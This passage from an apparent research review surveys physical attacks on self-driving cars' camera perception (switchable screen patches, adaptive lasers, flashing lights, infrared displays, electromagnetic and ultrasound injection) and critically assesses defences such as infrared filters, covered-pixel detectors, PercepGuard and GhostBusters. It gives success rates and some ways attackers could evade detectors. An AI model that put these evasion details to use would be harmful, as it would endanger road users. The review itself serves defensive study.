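A printed patch cannot carry out this attack because the pattern has to change between steps. For most attacks in the earlier experiments, runtime control helps the attacker avoid notice or choose a victim, but this attack requires it. Ma and colleagues played a video advertisement on a 32-inch monitor, with the patches in four of its frames.

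Ma and colleagues filmed the monitor from a moving car in 72 combinations of position, background and light, five times each, and ran the videos through Apollo's detector and tracker. The attack broke the link between the car and its track in 79% of the clips. It worked in 77% of the clips filmed on a sunny day, at about 20,000 lux, whereas the screens used by Hoory and colleagues mostly failed in sunshine. One likely reason is that the attack by Ma and colleagues needed only a few good frames. Their attacker also had full knowledge of the detector.

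To test whether the false tracks would affect driving, the team fed its measured displacements into Apollo in a driving simulator. According to the detailed results, the simulated car crashed or made an unnecessary emergency stop in 77.5% of runs with the attack. It did neither without the attack. The paper's abstract implies a failure rate of 84.4%, the average of a 72.5% collision rate and a 96.3% rate of unnecessary stops, and does not explain the difference.

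Speed affected the two scenarios in opposite ways. When a car ahead seemed to leave the lane, a slow victim vehicle often had time to recover before reaching it. When a parked car seemed to pull out, a fast victim vehicle could pass it before the software reacted. The simulation reused displacements from the filmed drives, so it did not test whether the patches would work at every simulated speed.

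Ma and colleagues did not test a commercial system, and they acknowledge that attacks of this kind have generally had little effect on such systems. In Apollo, camera errors mattered most when the camera was the main sensor. When lidar was the main sensor, it often corrected them.

A simulation can also overstate the danger by leaving out the driver and the car's emergency brakes. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023) includes both in tests of an attack on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The attack, tested on control software from a production system, caused hazards at 142.9 times the rate of the methods it was compared with. That ratio does not show how often hazards occurred, because the comparison methods may have had almost no success. The study also concludes that human drivers and basic safety mechanisms are important in preventing attacks.

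### A laser that adapts to the car

*Embodied Laser Attack* (Sun, Huang and Wei, 2024) describes an attack in which a learned program adjusts a laser beam on a traffic sign as a car approaches. The program cannot access the car's camera images, so a small neural network predicts where the sign will appear in them and how distorted it will look, using the car's position in footage from a fixed roadside camera. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, then sets the beam's angle, width and colour.

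In the earlier notation, δ(t) = g(o(t − τ)), where o is the car's position in the roadside image and g is the trained network. The delay τ was 0.13 to 0.22 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2 to 3 metres. The delay includes the computation time, but apparently not the time a real laser would take to move.

The main tests used the driving simulator CARLA, with four signs and three classifiers. The adaptive beam caused misreadings in 16% to 73% of frames, compared with 0% to 46% for a single beam optimised for many views, and was more effective in all 12 comparisons. The paper describes the three classifiers as unseen during training, but one appears to share its design with a model used to train the agent, so not all of these results show transfer.

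For a more realistic test, one person held up a stop sign while another walked towards it with a camera. The researchers then applied the attack to the videos, and the classifier misread 44% to 68% of frames, depending on the conditions. They did not use a real vehicle, and they seem to have added the laser to the images after filming. GhostStripe, the flickering lamp that Guo and colleagues adjusted with a roadside rangefinder, is therefore much better evidence that a feedback-driven attack can work on a real road.

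### Emergency lights and real incidents

Ordinary flashing lights can have an effect similar to a hiding attack. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated this after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They fitted red and blue lights to a white Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They then ran the video through standard object detectors.

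The detectors' confidence that a car was present stayed above 0.9 with the flashing lights off, but rose and fell with the flashes when they were on, dropping below 0.4 for three of the detectors. In one pair of frames, it fell from 0.98 to 0.03. Lens flare caused this by changing the car's brightness and contrast from frame to frame, mainly in the dark. The same problem appeared in video from six other driver-assistance cameras, and adding tracking software did not solve it.

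The detectors tested were not Tesla's own, and Feldman and colleagues say the crashes may have had other causes. Driver distraction had already emerged as a primary cause. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told the team it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. This supports the general concern but does not confirm the mechanism. Because the detectors recovered between flashes, the effect on a real car would also depend on how its software combines frames.

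An attacker could exploit the same weakness by turning on emergency lights when a chosen car approaches. This switchable attack would need no patch and no knowledge of the model, and the researchers bought their lights online. When they reported the problem, Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment were outside the scope of its bug bounty programme.

Nothing in the paper suggests that any of the 16 crashes was deliberate. The studies of phantoms, sign memory, tracking and lasers describe the researchers' own experiments and document no malicious use on the road. None of this work searched police, insurance or news records, so it cannot rule out such attacks. The WIRED article on Ben-Gurion University's site says that hackers have broken into digital billboards before, but gives no example of one being used against a car. Investigators could easily miss a phantom because,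 like the projected patterns, it leaves nothing on the road, and the driver may never notice it.

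## Defences in the camera and its hardware

Car makers can build cameras that block or detect an attacker's signal. Researchers have tested some of these defences, but have only suggested others in papers about attacks.

| Defence | Attacks it can affect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared filter | Infrared display or laser on a sign | Tested against the display |
| Colour-saturation detector | Infrared display | Tested with one type of camera |
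| Speckle detector | Infrared laser on a sign | Tested on 300 images |
| Covered-pixel detector | Electromagnetic interference | Tested on four sensors at close range |
| Global shutter | Laser and lamp stripes | One camera showed no laser stripes |
| Random row order | Laser and lamp stripes | Suggested |
| Longer exposure | Lamp stripes | Tested in a laboratory |
| Stripe detector | Laser stripes | Tested on digitally altered images |
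| Insulating or filtering motion sensors | Blur caused by sound | Suggested |
| Several cameras | Attacks on a single camera | Suggested |

### Blocking infrared light

Kühr and colleagues filmed their spinning infrared display using the same type of sensor with and without an infrared cutoff filter. The classifiers ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small misclassified the sign in every image taken without the filter, but classified it correctly in every image taken with the filter, with an average confidence of about 93%. This was true for both shapes that the display showed.

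The filter removes the light before any software processes the image, so it should protect any model. It should also stop the infrared laser spots that Sato and colleagues projected onto signs. They did not test this, but they recommend that car makers use either filters or a detector.

The main drawback is poorer night vision. The filtered images in the test were visibly darker because they lacked infrared reflections from the surroundings. Neither team measured how many pedestrians or lane markings a car would miss at night with a filter, so it is unclear how much safety a maker would give up. Kühr and colleagues add that fitting filters to cars already on the road may not be feasible.

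### Detecting infrared light in the image

A camera without an infrared filter may still be able to recognise infrared light by its colour. On the sensor that Kühr and colleagues used, the light looks magenta, which is strong in red and blue and weaker in green. Their detector first finds patches where all three colours are at or near their maximum. It then counts the very bright red, green and blue values in and around each patch, and raises an alarm if the red and blue counts are both higher than the green count.

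The detector found from 55.5% of attacked images, with a 20-centimetre display on the speed limit sign, to 98.9%, with the stop sign at night. The researchers say that detection falls for smaller displays, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the detector found 66.3% of images with a 10-centimetre display and 98.3% with the portable 15-centimetre one.

The rule raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 benign images, the equivalent of 15 minutes of driving at 30 frames a second. These images came from the attack experiments and showed the same two signs repeatedly. A real road has brake lights, neon signs and sunsets, any of which might produce a bright patch with a reddish or purplish edge. The rule also depends on how one sensor responds to infrared, so a car maker would have to derive it again for each new sensor.

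Sato and colleagues' detector looks for speckle, the grain in a laser spot. In the part of the image where the model has found a sign, it keeps only the colours that infrared produces on the camera in use. It then removes the smooth areas and raises an alarm if more than 1% of the area it is examining has fine grain.

By day, the detector found 96% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.7% of benign images. At night the figures were 92% and 6.7%. Each test used only 75 attacked and 75 benign images, so the daytime false alarm rate comes from just two false alarms. A true rate of 0.5% or 9% would also be consistent with that result. The researchers had measured the colour ranges in the same outdoor experiments that supplied the test images, which probably made the detector's task easier.

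The detector also needs the model to find the sign first, so it has nothing to examine if the attack hides the sign completely. An attacker who knows about the defence might be able to remove the grain. Sato and colleagues note that several lasers together could saturate the spot, and a saturated spot would probably look smooth.

### Watching the covered pixels

Many image sensors have pixels at the edge that sit under an opaque cover. Even in complete darkness, a pixel gives a small reading because of heat and electronic noise. The camera uses the covered pixels to measure this reading and corrects the rest of the image for it. The covered pixels are otherwise identical to the others, and the sensor reads them out as part of the same rows.

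*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* proposes using these pixels as an alarm. Their readings do not depend on the scene, so a sudden change suggests that something other than light is affecting the sensor.

Without an attack, a covered pixel's reading is K = n, where n is random noise. Let N(x) be the probability that the noise is at most x. The detector raises an alarm when K is above a threshold θ, so a clean row causes a false alarm with probability 1 − N(θ). The designer chooses θ to make this small. (The paper sets N(θ) itself equal to a small tolerance ε, which would raise an alarm on nearly every clean row. The intended value is presumably 1 − ε.)

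The tolerance has to be tiny because each image has many rows (1,944 for the sensor used in most of the tests). If one clean row in 1,000 exceeded the threshold, and the rows were independent, about 86% of clean images would cause a false alarm.

Now suppose that an attack raises the reading by δ. The row escapes detection only if n + δ ≤ θ, which has probability N(θ − δ). If the attack affects r rows and they are independent, the probability that all of them escape is

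N(θ − δ)^r.

For example, if each row has a 0.9 chance of escaping detection and the attack affects 50 rows, the attack goes undetected about 0.5% of the time.

#### Are the rows independent?

The researchers assume that rows are roughly independent. This is plausible for much of the electronic noise, but a single signal disturbs all the rows through the same wiring, so δ is likely to be low in many rows at once. If the 50 rows behaved like ten blocks of five identical rows, the attack would escape about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If all 50 behaved identically, it would escape 90% of the time.

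The formula also keeps the threshold θ fixed, but a detector that checks more rows needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. In one test, the researchers varied the share of rows they checked and set the threshold so that the miss and false-alarm rates were equal. Both rates were 18.8% with three or four rows, 8.4% with about 19 and 2.5% with all of them. Checking more rows helps, but much less than the formula suggests for a fixed threshold.

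The independence assumption is harder to defend for successive images. The researchers calculate from an error rate of 2.7% per image that an attack would escape detection for 30 images in a row with probability 0.027^30, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. But an attack that escapes detection in one image because little of its signal reaches the sensor will probably escape in the next for the same reason. If the result were the same in all 30 images, the probability would be 2.7%.

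#### How well the detector was tested

The detector had error rates between 0.9% and 4.2% on four sensors with the spread of the covered pixels' readings as its measure. It took about 0.1 milliseconds per image on a small hobbyist computer, which is easily fast enough to run on every frame. The researchers report that a leading sensor manufacturer confirmed that it could be built into products.

The researchers placed the antenna 5 to 20 centimetres from the sensor in all the tests. At 20 centimetres the interference left no visible stripes, and the covered pixels didn't react either. They argue that distance doesn't matter because the detector responds to whatever reaches the sensor. This is reasonable, but they didn't test a stronger signal from farther away. Most commercial sensors don't give users access to the covered pixels, so the researchers imitated them by covering ordinary ones.

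They also did not test an attacker who knows about the defence. Their experiments used bursts of a simple wave, each lasting at least a fifth of a frame, or several hundred rows. They argue that even a brief signal would reach covered pixels, because the sensor exposes some rows while it reads out others. But in their setup the interference entered through the cable, which carries the readings in sequence, so precisely timed interference might miss the covered pixels.

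Shielding, grounding and electrical filters can reduce the interference that gets in. Electronic products already have to meet interference standards, but these deal with accidental interference. According to the same researchers, earlier attacks succeeded against systems that complied with them.

### Changing the shutter and exposure

A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so a laser pulse brightens the whole image instead of leaving stripes. Köhler and colleagues suggest global shutters for this reason, and the one global-shutter camera they tested showed no stripes. A laser could still blind such a camera, but blinding is easier to detect.

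Global shutters cost more because they need either extra memory or a CCD sensor. A CCD could replace one weakness with another, since Ren and colleagues injected whole pictures into CCD cameras. A global shutter would still record the colour of a lamp shining on a sign, but as uniform colour instead of stripes. Uniform coloured light is enough to trigger the patches made by Jiang and colleagues.

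Guo and colleagues suggest keeping the rolling shutter but exposing the rows in random order, which might be cheaper. This would scatter a stripe across the image, so an attacker could no longer place a chosen pattern on a sign. It might not prevent hiding attacks, though, because it could turn thick stripes into thin ones, which hid more objects in Köhler and colleagues' tests.

Longer exposures also weaken the stripes. Sayles (2021) noted this in *Invisible Perturbations* for an earlier attack with flickering light, and Guo and colleagues measured the effect on GhostStripe using a laboratory model of a road. The version of GhostStripe that aims for a chosen wrong label worked at every simulated distance when the exposure was 1/750 of a second or shorter. At 1/500 of a second it worked only within about 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 it never worked, although the classifier still often misread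 the sign at short range.

The drawback is motion blur. A car at 50 km/h travels about 5.6 centimetres in 1/250 of a second. Guo and colleagues argue that self-driving cars usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second, but their source for this is a general photography guide. They did not measure the blur, and it may be less of a problem than they assume, because a distant sign straight ahead moves little in the image.

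Longer exposures would also help attackers who use the infrared display or sound. Varying the exposure at random would probably achieve little unless some exposures were long, because GhostStripe patterns prepared for one short exposure still worked over a wide range of others.

Another defence is to detect the stripes without changing the shutter. Köhler and colleagues added a small classifier to the first layer of an object detector and trained it to recognise the stripes. It was correct on 98.8% to 99.6% of 3,560 test images, depending on the detector, with at most 11 false alarms, and added almost no computing time. But all the stripes came from one camera and were added to the driving videos digitally, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier would recognise stripes from another camera or a real attack on a moving car.

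### Protecting the motion sensors

Ultrasound can cause false corrections in image stabilisation because the motion sensor measures movement at regular intervals. A vibration much faster than the rate of measurement can look like slow movement, just as a fast-spinning wheel can appear to turn slowly on film.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a low-pass filter, which removes fast vibrations from the electrical signal. The filter must act before the sensor takes its measurements, because afterwards the false movement looks the same as real movement. They also suggest surrounding the sensor with sound-insulating material, such as metallic microfibre fabric.

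Sound insulation or a filter would keep Zhu and colleagues' printed patch dormant if it prevented the blur that triggers the patch. Similar protection might help against the sound attack on a drone's camera mount. Zhu and colleagues tested neither measure, so it is unknown how much sound the insulation would block or whether the filter would make stabilisation worse. The insulation would also have to work against an emitter attached to the car, which can be within a few centimetres of the camera.

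### Using several cameras

Laser, ultrasound and radio attacks often depend on the details of one camera, so a second camera may still produce a normal image. Guo and colleagues also expect GhostStripe to fail on cameras with a different exposure, focal length or sensor size, but they did not test this.

The benefit of using several cameras depends on how the car combines them. Guo and colleagues point out that Baidu's Apollo gives priority to one camera for recognising traffic lights and uses another as a backup. An attacker can then concentrate on the first. If both cameras have equal weight, Köhler and colleagues note, the car has to work out which one to trust when they disagree.

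Cameras that differ in a known way would make that easier. For example, a car could have one camera with a filter that blocks infrared and one without. A bright shape that appeared only in the unfiltered image would probably be infrared. The car could then read the sign with the filtered camera and use the other for night vision. None of these researchers tested such a pair.

### Visible light on a sign

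Each of these defences covers one physical channel or a few closely related ones. A car could have an infrared filter, a covered-pixel detector, a global shutter and well-protected motion sensors, and still misread a stop sign with a pattern projected onto it. The projector's light is visible, so it passes through the filter. It doesn't disturb the covered pixels or the motion sensors, and the attack doesn't depend on when each row of pixels is exposed. Any other camera with a view of the sign will also record the pattern.

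Kühr and colleagues built a version of their spinning display with visible coloured lamps, which showed how easily an attacker can move from one channel to another. Blue, cyan and magenta circles caused a stop sign to be misread in every frame at 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres, at all three brightness levels tested. Red, green and yellow circles were less reliable, and none worked at 5 metres. People can see these colours, so the attack is less covert.

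An infrared filter would not block this version. The colour-saturation detector would probably miss the cyan circle as well, because cyan contains little red. In these cases the camera records the scene accurately, and its hardware cannot distinguish an attacker's coloured light from that of a shop window.

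## Defences in the model and across time

When the camera records an attacker's light accurately, the defence has to come from the model or from software that checks its output. Researchers designed many such defences for printed patches, which are small and never change. Projected light, blur and laser stripes can cover far more of the picture than a patch, and an attacker who controls them at runtime can also choose when they start and stop.

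### Looking for a small, influential region

SentiNet, a detector for physical attacks on classifiers, relies on adversarial patches working on almost any image. It finds the part of the image that most influenced the classifier's answer and pastes it onto other, harmless images. If the classifier mislabels those too, the pasted piece is probably a patch. A large piece can also cause errors just by covering part of the image, so SentiNet repeats the test with a meaningless pattern, such as a checkerboard, in the same shape. It compares both results with what is normal for harmless images.

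Lovisotto and colleagues tested SentiNet on frames of their projector attack. At 120 lux, where the projections fooled both sign classifiers almost every time, SentiNet passed 93% to 95% of the frames as harmless. The average over all light levels was about 96%, but that includes brighter settings where the projection often failed, leaving less to detect. The projections evaded SentiNet without being designed to, because they spread over the whole sign. The region that influences the classifier is therefore large, as it is in an ordinary picture of a sign.

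A triggered patch fits SentiNet's assumption better because it is small. But while the patch is dormant, it should have little influence on the classifier's output, so a survey car running SentiNet would probably not detect it.

Lovisotto and colleagues also tried randomly resizing and shifting each image before classification. This didn't help, because they had already optimised the projections to work at many distances and angles. At 600 lux, the defence raised the share of frames in which Gtsrb-CNN missed the sign from 13% to 51%, because the classifier itself performed poorly on resized and shifted images.

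### Certificates for patches of limited size

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a certain kind can change the answer. PatchCleanser, a leading example for classifiers, guards against any patch up to a size the defender chooses. The defender prepares a set of masks, which are blank squares in different positions, so that at least one of them will completely cover any patch of that size. PatchCleanser then works as follows:

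1. It classifies the image once with each mask. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If some masks give a minority label, it adds every mask in turn to each of those masked images. If all the answers for one of them match its minority label, it outputs that label.
3. Otherwise it outputs the majority label.

Write x for the clean image, y for its correct label and mᵢ for the masks. The guarantee holds if

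f(x with mᵢ and mⱼ) = y for every pair i, j.

Now suppose an attacker adds a patch, and the mask m\* covers it. With m\* in place the label is y, so the masks can't all agree on a wrong label. A wrong minority label fails the second step, because adding m\* changes the label back to y. If y is itself the minority label, it passes the second step, because every pair that includes m\* gives y.

The proof holds whatever the patch shows, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the pattern on a small screen from frame to frame, as long as the pattern stays within the size limit. But ultrasound blur affects the whole picture and a projection can cover the whole sign, so no mask could remove either one and leave the sign readable.

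The condition on the masks is also hard to meet for traffic signs. A classifier can often recognise a dog with part of the picture missing, but a mask over one digit can make a 35 mph sign indistinguishable from an 85 mph one. Sato and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on simulated infrared laser spots and found that it certified a wrong label in 13% of clean cases and 54% of attacked ones (the 33.5% in their abstract is the average). No attacked image received a correct certified label. On the stop sign, the laser spots never fooled one of the classifiers until PatchCleanser was added, after which it misread every attacked image.

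These failures don't contradict the theorem, which applies only when the classifier is right under every pair of masks. A defender can check this on test images with known labels. On the road, the software can only check whether the classifier's answers agree, and they may agree on a wrong answer when masks hide the important digit. The spots were also about 10 pixels wide, while the masks in this test allowed for patches of only 9 pixels, so the guarantee didn't cover the attacked cases. Even with masks for 12-pixel patches, PatchCleanser reduced accuracy.

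### Training against the attack

Adversarial training trains a model to label attacked images correctly. Lovisotto and colleagues retrained their two sign classifiers on images with small digital changes to the pixels, then replayed the videos of their projector attack. At 120 lux, the attack's success rate fell from 99.96% to 20.2% of frames for Gtsrb-CNN and from 100% to 0.06% for Lisa-CNN. The benefit was less consistent in brighter light. At 300 lux, the rate for Gtsrb-CNN fell only from 56.5% to 48.2%.

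Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by 0.39 and 0.35 percentage points. The first drop raised Gtsrb-CNN's errors by a quarter, because it had misread only 1.53% of signs before retraining. A more serious limitation is that Lovisotto and colleagues had made the projections for the original classifiers. An attacker who knew about the defence would make new ones for the retrained versions, and the team acknowledge that they did not test this.

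Training on altered images can also have a drawback that ordinary tests miss. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, studied models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In simulation, a spotlight with optimised colour, brightness, height and width reduced an unprotected model's success rate on three sets of tasks from between 58% and 89% to 0%. The team then trained a second model on images with randomly altered colour, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Under the spotlight, it completed 47% to 93% of tasks, about as many as in ordinary light.

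It did this by learning to ignore colour. When the researchers converted the images to greyscale, the unprotected model completed at most 10% of tasks, but the second model did as well as before. The simulated tasks rarely required the robot to tell apart objects of the same shape by colour, so the problem did not show in the scores. It appeared when a real robot arm was told to pick up either a red or a blue ball. The table gives the success rates over 80 attempts.

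| Training images | Ordinary light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Hue and other properties altered | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Other properties altered, hue unchanged (ChromaGuard) | 95.0% | 88.8% |

In ordinary light, 90% of the second model's failures came from grasping the wrong ball. ChromaGuard, the team's defence, avoids this by never altering the hue. It also raised another robot model's success rate under the spotlight from 18.8% to 55.0%, but that model often confused the colours even in ordinary light.

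A car maker could make the same mistake by training a model to withstand coloured light and testing it only on stop signs. The model might then be unreliable at reading traffic lights. In all of these tests, Watanabe and colleagues kept the spotlight the same throughout each attempt, so they did not test light that changes while the robot is moving, as it could in a runtime-controlled attack.

### Comparing frames

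Software can also check whether detections make sense over time. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a monitor that flags objects that keep appearing and disappearing in successive frames. *PerceMon* (2021) presents a tool that checks rules of this kind while a vehicle is driving. One rule is that a confidently detected object away from the edge of the picture must have been present in the previous frame. Another is that an object's boxes in successive frames must overlap by more than 30%.

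A phantom stop sign that appeared in the middle of the picture would break the first rule immediately, but so would a real pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Ordinary detectors also often lose an object between frames, as *PerceMon* points out, so strict rules will cause false alarms.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a defence that predicts where each object should be next and compares the prediction with what the lidar detects. The paper leaves attackers who inject false data over continuous frames to future work. They are hard to catch with this method because a false object that appears in every frame and moves plausibly never jumps away from its predicted position.

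### Testing whether an object moves like its class

Man, Muller and colleagues propose a check called PercepGuard in *That Person Moves Like A Car*. For each object, the vehicle's tracker produces a sequence of boxes, each defined by its position, height and width. PercepGuard feeds these to a small neural network that guesses the object's class from the boxes alone. If the guess differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. For example, a car that an attacker has disguised as a person usually still has a wide box and moves like a car.

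PercepGuard raised false alarms for about 5% of objects in real driving videos and 8% in simulated ones. If a car is tracking 20 objects and the errors are independent, a 5% rate gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Man and colleagues say that five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, are enough for a decision. But their videos had only five frames a second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. The test doesn't show whether 0.17 seconds of movement would be enough.

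The table gives the share of simulated attacks that PercepGuard detected when the attacker tried to make a car look like a person. In the last four rows, PercepGuard also used its own vehicle's speed and that vehicle's speed relative to the object.

| Attacker | Speeds used | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of PercepGuard, patch on the car | No | 99.6% to 100% |
| Defence-aware, patch on the car | No | 85.7% to 98.7% |
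| Defence-aware, light over more than half the picture | No | 42.4% |
| Defence-aware, patch on the car | Yes | 99.4% |
| Defence-aware, light over much of the scene | Yes | 96.9% |
| Defence-aware, patch and false reading of the car's own speed | Yes | 85.3% |
| Defence-aware, patch and false readings of both speeds | Yes | 72.7% |

A defence-aware attacker can make a car's box tall and narrow, like a person's. Making its movement plausible is much harder, because a person wouldn't stay directly in front of a car travelling at 40 mph, and PercepGuard can detect this if it knows that car's speed. However, the tests without speed used real videos and the tests with speed used simulated ones, so some of the improvement may come from the change of data.

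The researchers also tested attacks on the road, using a 40-inch monitor on the back of the vehicle in front or a small projector on the dashboard of the car behind. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two when both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The defence-aware patches did no better than the others, because real conditions made the bounding boxes jump around more. But the monitor was only large enough for a small patch, the kind that PercepGuard had detected most reliably in simulation.

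Another group's test of PercepGuard was less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, reports an F1 score of 0.781 on a set that included 147 attacks. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. On a set with equal numbers of attacked and normal objects, a detector that caught 99% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 5% of the normal objects would score 0.97.

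PercepGuard has a more basic weakness against attacks that do not change an object's label. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack that draws an autonomous tracking system closer to its target. PercepGuard flagged the defence-aware version 2.8% of the time, less often than it flags harmless objects. The screen attack by Ma and colleagues, which shifts a car's apparent path, evaded PercepGuard 98.8% of the time. A car that seems to be changing lanes is still moving like a car, so PercepGuard can miss such attacks, although Man and colleagues had thought their method might catch them.

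Two related defences did little better against the same screen attack. PhySense, by Yu, Li and colleagues, examines an object's appearance, behaviour and interactions with other objects, and tries to detect and correct wrong labels. The attack evaded it 89.2% of the time. VOGUES, which compares tracked objects with separate estimates of their pose, raised false alarms 95% of the time in normal traffic. According to Ma and colleagues, it often matched a pose to the wrong object when several were in view.

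### Judging light, surface, surroundings and depth

Nassi and colleagues built a defence called GhostBusters against their own phantom signs. Each time the detector finds a sign, four small neural networks examine different aspects of the image:

- **Light:** the sign's brightness, because a projected sign usually emits more light than a real one reflects.
- **Surface:** the texture, which may show bricks or leaves behind a projection.
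- **Context:** the surroundings, with the sign itself blanked out.
- **Depth:** how the picture shifts between frames as the car moves.

A fifth network combines their outputs and classifies the sign as real or phantom. In a test on 5,108 images, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms, while a single network trained for the same job detected 97.6%. A test of this size can't rule out a false alarm rate of around one in a thousand. GhostBusters takes 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a powerful graphics card, which is fast enough to use while driving.

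Nassi and colleagues collected the real signs at night and projected the phantoms onto nine surfaces, so the results don't show how well GhostBusters would work in daylight, or on a screen like the one that stopped the Tesla. They tested defence-aware attacks by altering the images digitally with eight methods, and the combined system was much more accurate than the individual networks. But they did not project a pattern designed to fool both the sign detector and GhostBusters.

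A pattern projected onto a real stop sign would be harder for GhostBusters to detect than a phantom. The sign is in a sensible place and has the right depth, so only the light and surface networks would be much help in detecting the projection. If the projection hides the sign completely from the detector, GhostBusters cannot examine it, because it checks only objects that the detector has found. PercepGuard has the same limitation.

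### Adding lidar and maps

Lidar can show that a pedestrian projected onto the road has no solid body. It is less useful against a stop sign shown on a billboard, because the billboard is a real object. It also does little to correct a misread speed limit, since it mainly measures shape and distance.

The benefit also depends on how the car combines its sensors. In Apollo, lidar often corrected camera errors when lidar was the main sensor, but the attack by Ma and colleagues succeeded 76.8% of the time when the camera was the main sensor. They point out that many commercial systems, including Tesla's, rely mainly on cameras. The survey of safety monitors describes another way to combine sensors, in which the car plans a route from each one separately and looks for disagreements.

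Attackers can also target the lidar. According to the trade magazine Power Systems Design, researchers at Duke University carried out an undetected attack that made nearby objects seem closer or farther away than they were. They suggested adding 3D cameras or sharing data between nearby cars as defences.

A map of known signs could help against hiding attacks, which most of these checks miss. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can prepare to stop even if its camera does not detect the sign. A map is weaker evidence against a false sign, because roadworks add real signs that the map does not show. Man and colleagues list maps among the information PercepGuard could use, but they tested it only with speeds.

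### Does switching help the attacker?

If a car suddenly stops detecting a sign it was tracking, that change is evidence of an attack, and a fixed sticker would not produce it. The attacker can avoid the sudden change by starting before the car first detects the sign, which is necessary anyway if the car remembers signs. However, starting early gives the car more frames in which to detect the attack. An attacker with a projector could also fade the pattern in gradually.

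A brief creating attack is harder to catch with a check that averages over time. Suppose software gives each frame a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm when the average over the last n frames exceeds θ. An attack that scores s for m frames, with all other frames scoring 0, escapes if

m ≤ nθ / s.

With n = 30, θ = 0.3 and s = 0.9, an attack can last up to 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames a second, without setting off the alarm. Reducing n to 10 lowers this limit to 3 frames, but a brief reflection from a shop window could then also set off the alarm.

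The screen attack by Ma and colleagues, which exploits the tracker's slow filter, needed an average of only 2.8 frames across the systems they tested digitally. They suggest stricter rules for keeping the path of an object that has disappeared, perhaps based on how confident the tracker is, but the car might then lose track of a real pedestrian who passes behind a parked van.

Waiting for more frames before reacting also delays the response to real objects. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in half a second.

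Switching also means that the survey car reads the stop sign correctly and the taxi does not. If the two cars shared their readings, the difference would be evidence of an attack, or at least a reason to inspect the sign. Sharing data could therefore undermine the main advantage of a selective attack, although none of these studies tested this defence.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

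A high detection rate is weak evidence that a defence works if the attacker in the test did not try to avoid detection. Sato and colleagues consider defences without a mathematical guarantee generally vulnerable to attackers who adapt, so they chose to test PatchCleanser, which has one. Tests of defences against runtime-controlled attacks should also let a defence-aware attacker choose when the attack starts, how long it lasts and how quickly it changes.

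Better tools for testing fixed patches already exist. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, reconstruct a real place in 3D from photographs, add a patch and check how it performs from many viewpoints. Their results were 99.3% consistent with real photographs of patches, compared with 93.5% for the usual method of transforming a flat image. They found that a patch that works from one viewpoint often fails from others. They describe its effectiveness as the set

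E = {θ : S(θ) = 1},

where θ now stands for the viewing conditions, such as distance and angle, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under them.

Yuan and Zhang deliberately exclude displays that change over time. To cover a switchable attack, a tester would need one set for each active state and another for unwanted effects in the dormant state. To judge a defence, the tester would also have to record where the attack succeeds without raising an alarm. Timing would also matter, because a defence might miss a pattern active for four frames but catch it after forty.

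### What the car should do after an alarm

Most of these defences raise an alarm and leave the car's response to other software. The right response depends partly on how many alarms are false. Suppose an attacker targets one tracked object in a million, and a defence detects 99% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate. It would raise about 50,000 false alarms for every real attack it detected. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it would raise about 100.

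An emergency stop would therefore be a poor response to a single alarm. It could also be what the attacker wants, since Man and colleagues designed their test around an attack that makes a car brake hard for a nonexistent pedestrian on a motorway. Slowing gently is safer in most situations and gives the camera more time to collect evidence. Handing control to a driver works only if the driver is attentive and has enough time, which may not be true a few seconds before a junction.

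Ignoring a suspicious object can be worse than stopping for it. If GhostBusters wrongly rejects a real stop sign and the car drives on, the result is the same as in a hiding attack. An attacker might be able to cause this by shining a plain bright light on the sign, without designing a pattern to fool the sign detector. The car should therefore require much stronger evidence to dismiss a stop sign than to slow down for one.

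Attackers could also trigger false alarms repeatedly, either to disrupt traffic or to persuade the operator to make the detector less sensitive. Responding to alarms with only a modest reduction in speed would make disrupting traffic less rewarding. It is harder to stop attackers from influencing the operator, because an operator who sees hundreds of false alarms at one junction has good reason to suspect that the detector is faulty.

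Recordings would help the operator tell the difference. The car could keep the last few seconds of raw images in memory and, when an alarm sounds, save them with the exposure settings and the vehicle's speed. Raw images are preferable because compression can remove fine details such as laser speckle. Investigators could then run checks that are too slow for a moving car, and compare the recordings with other vehicles' images of the same sign.
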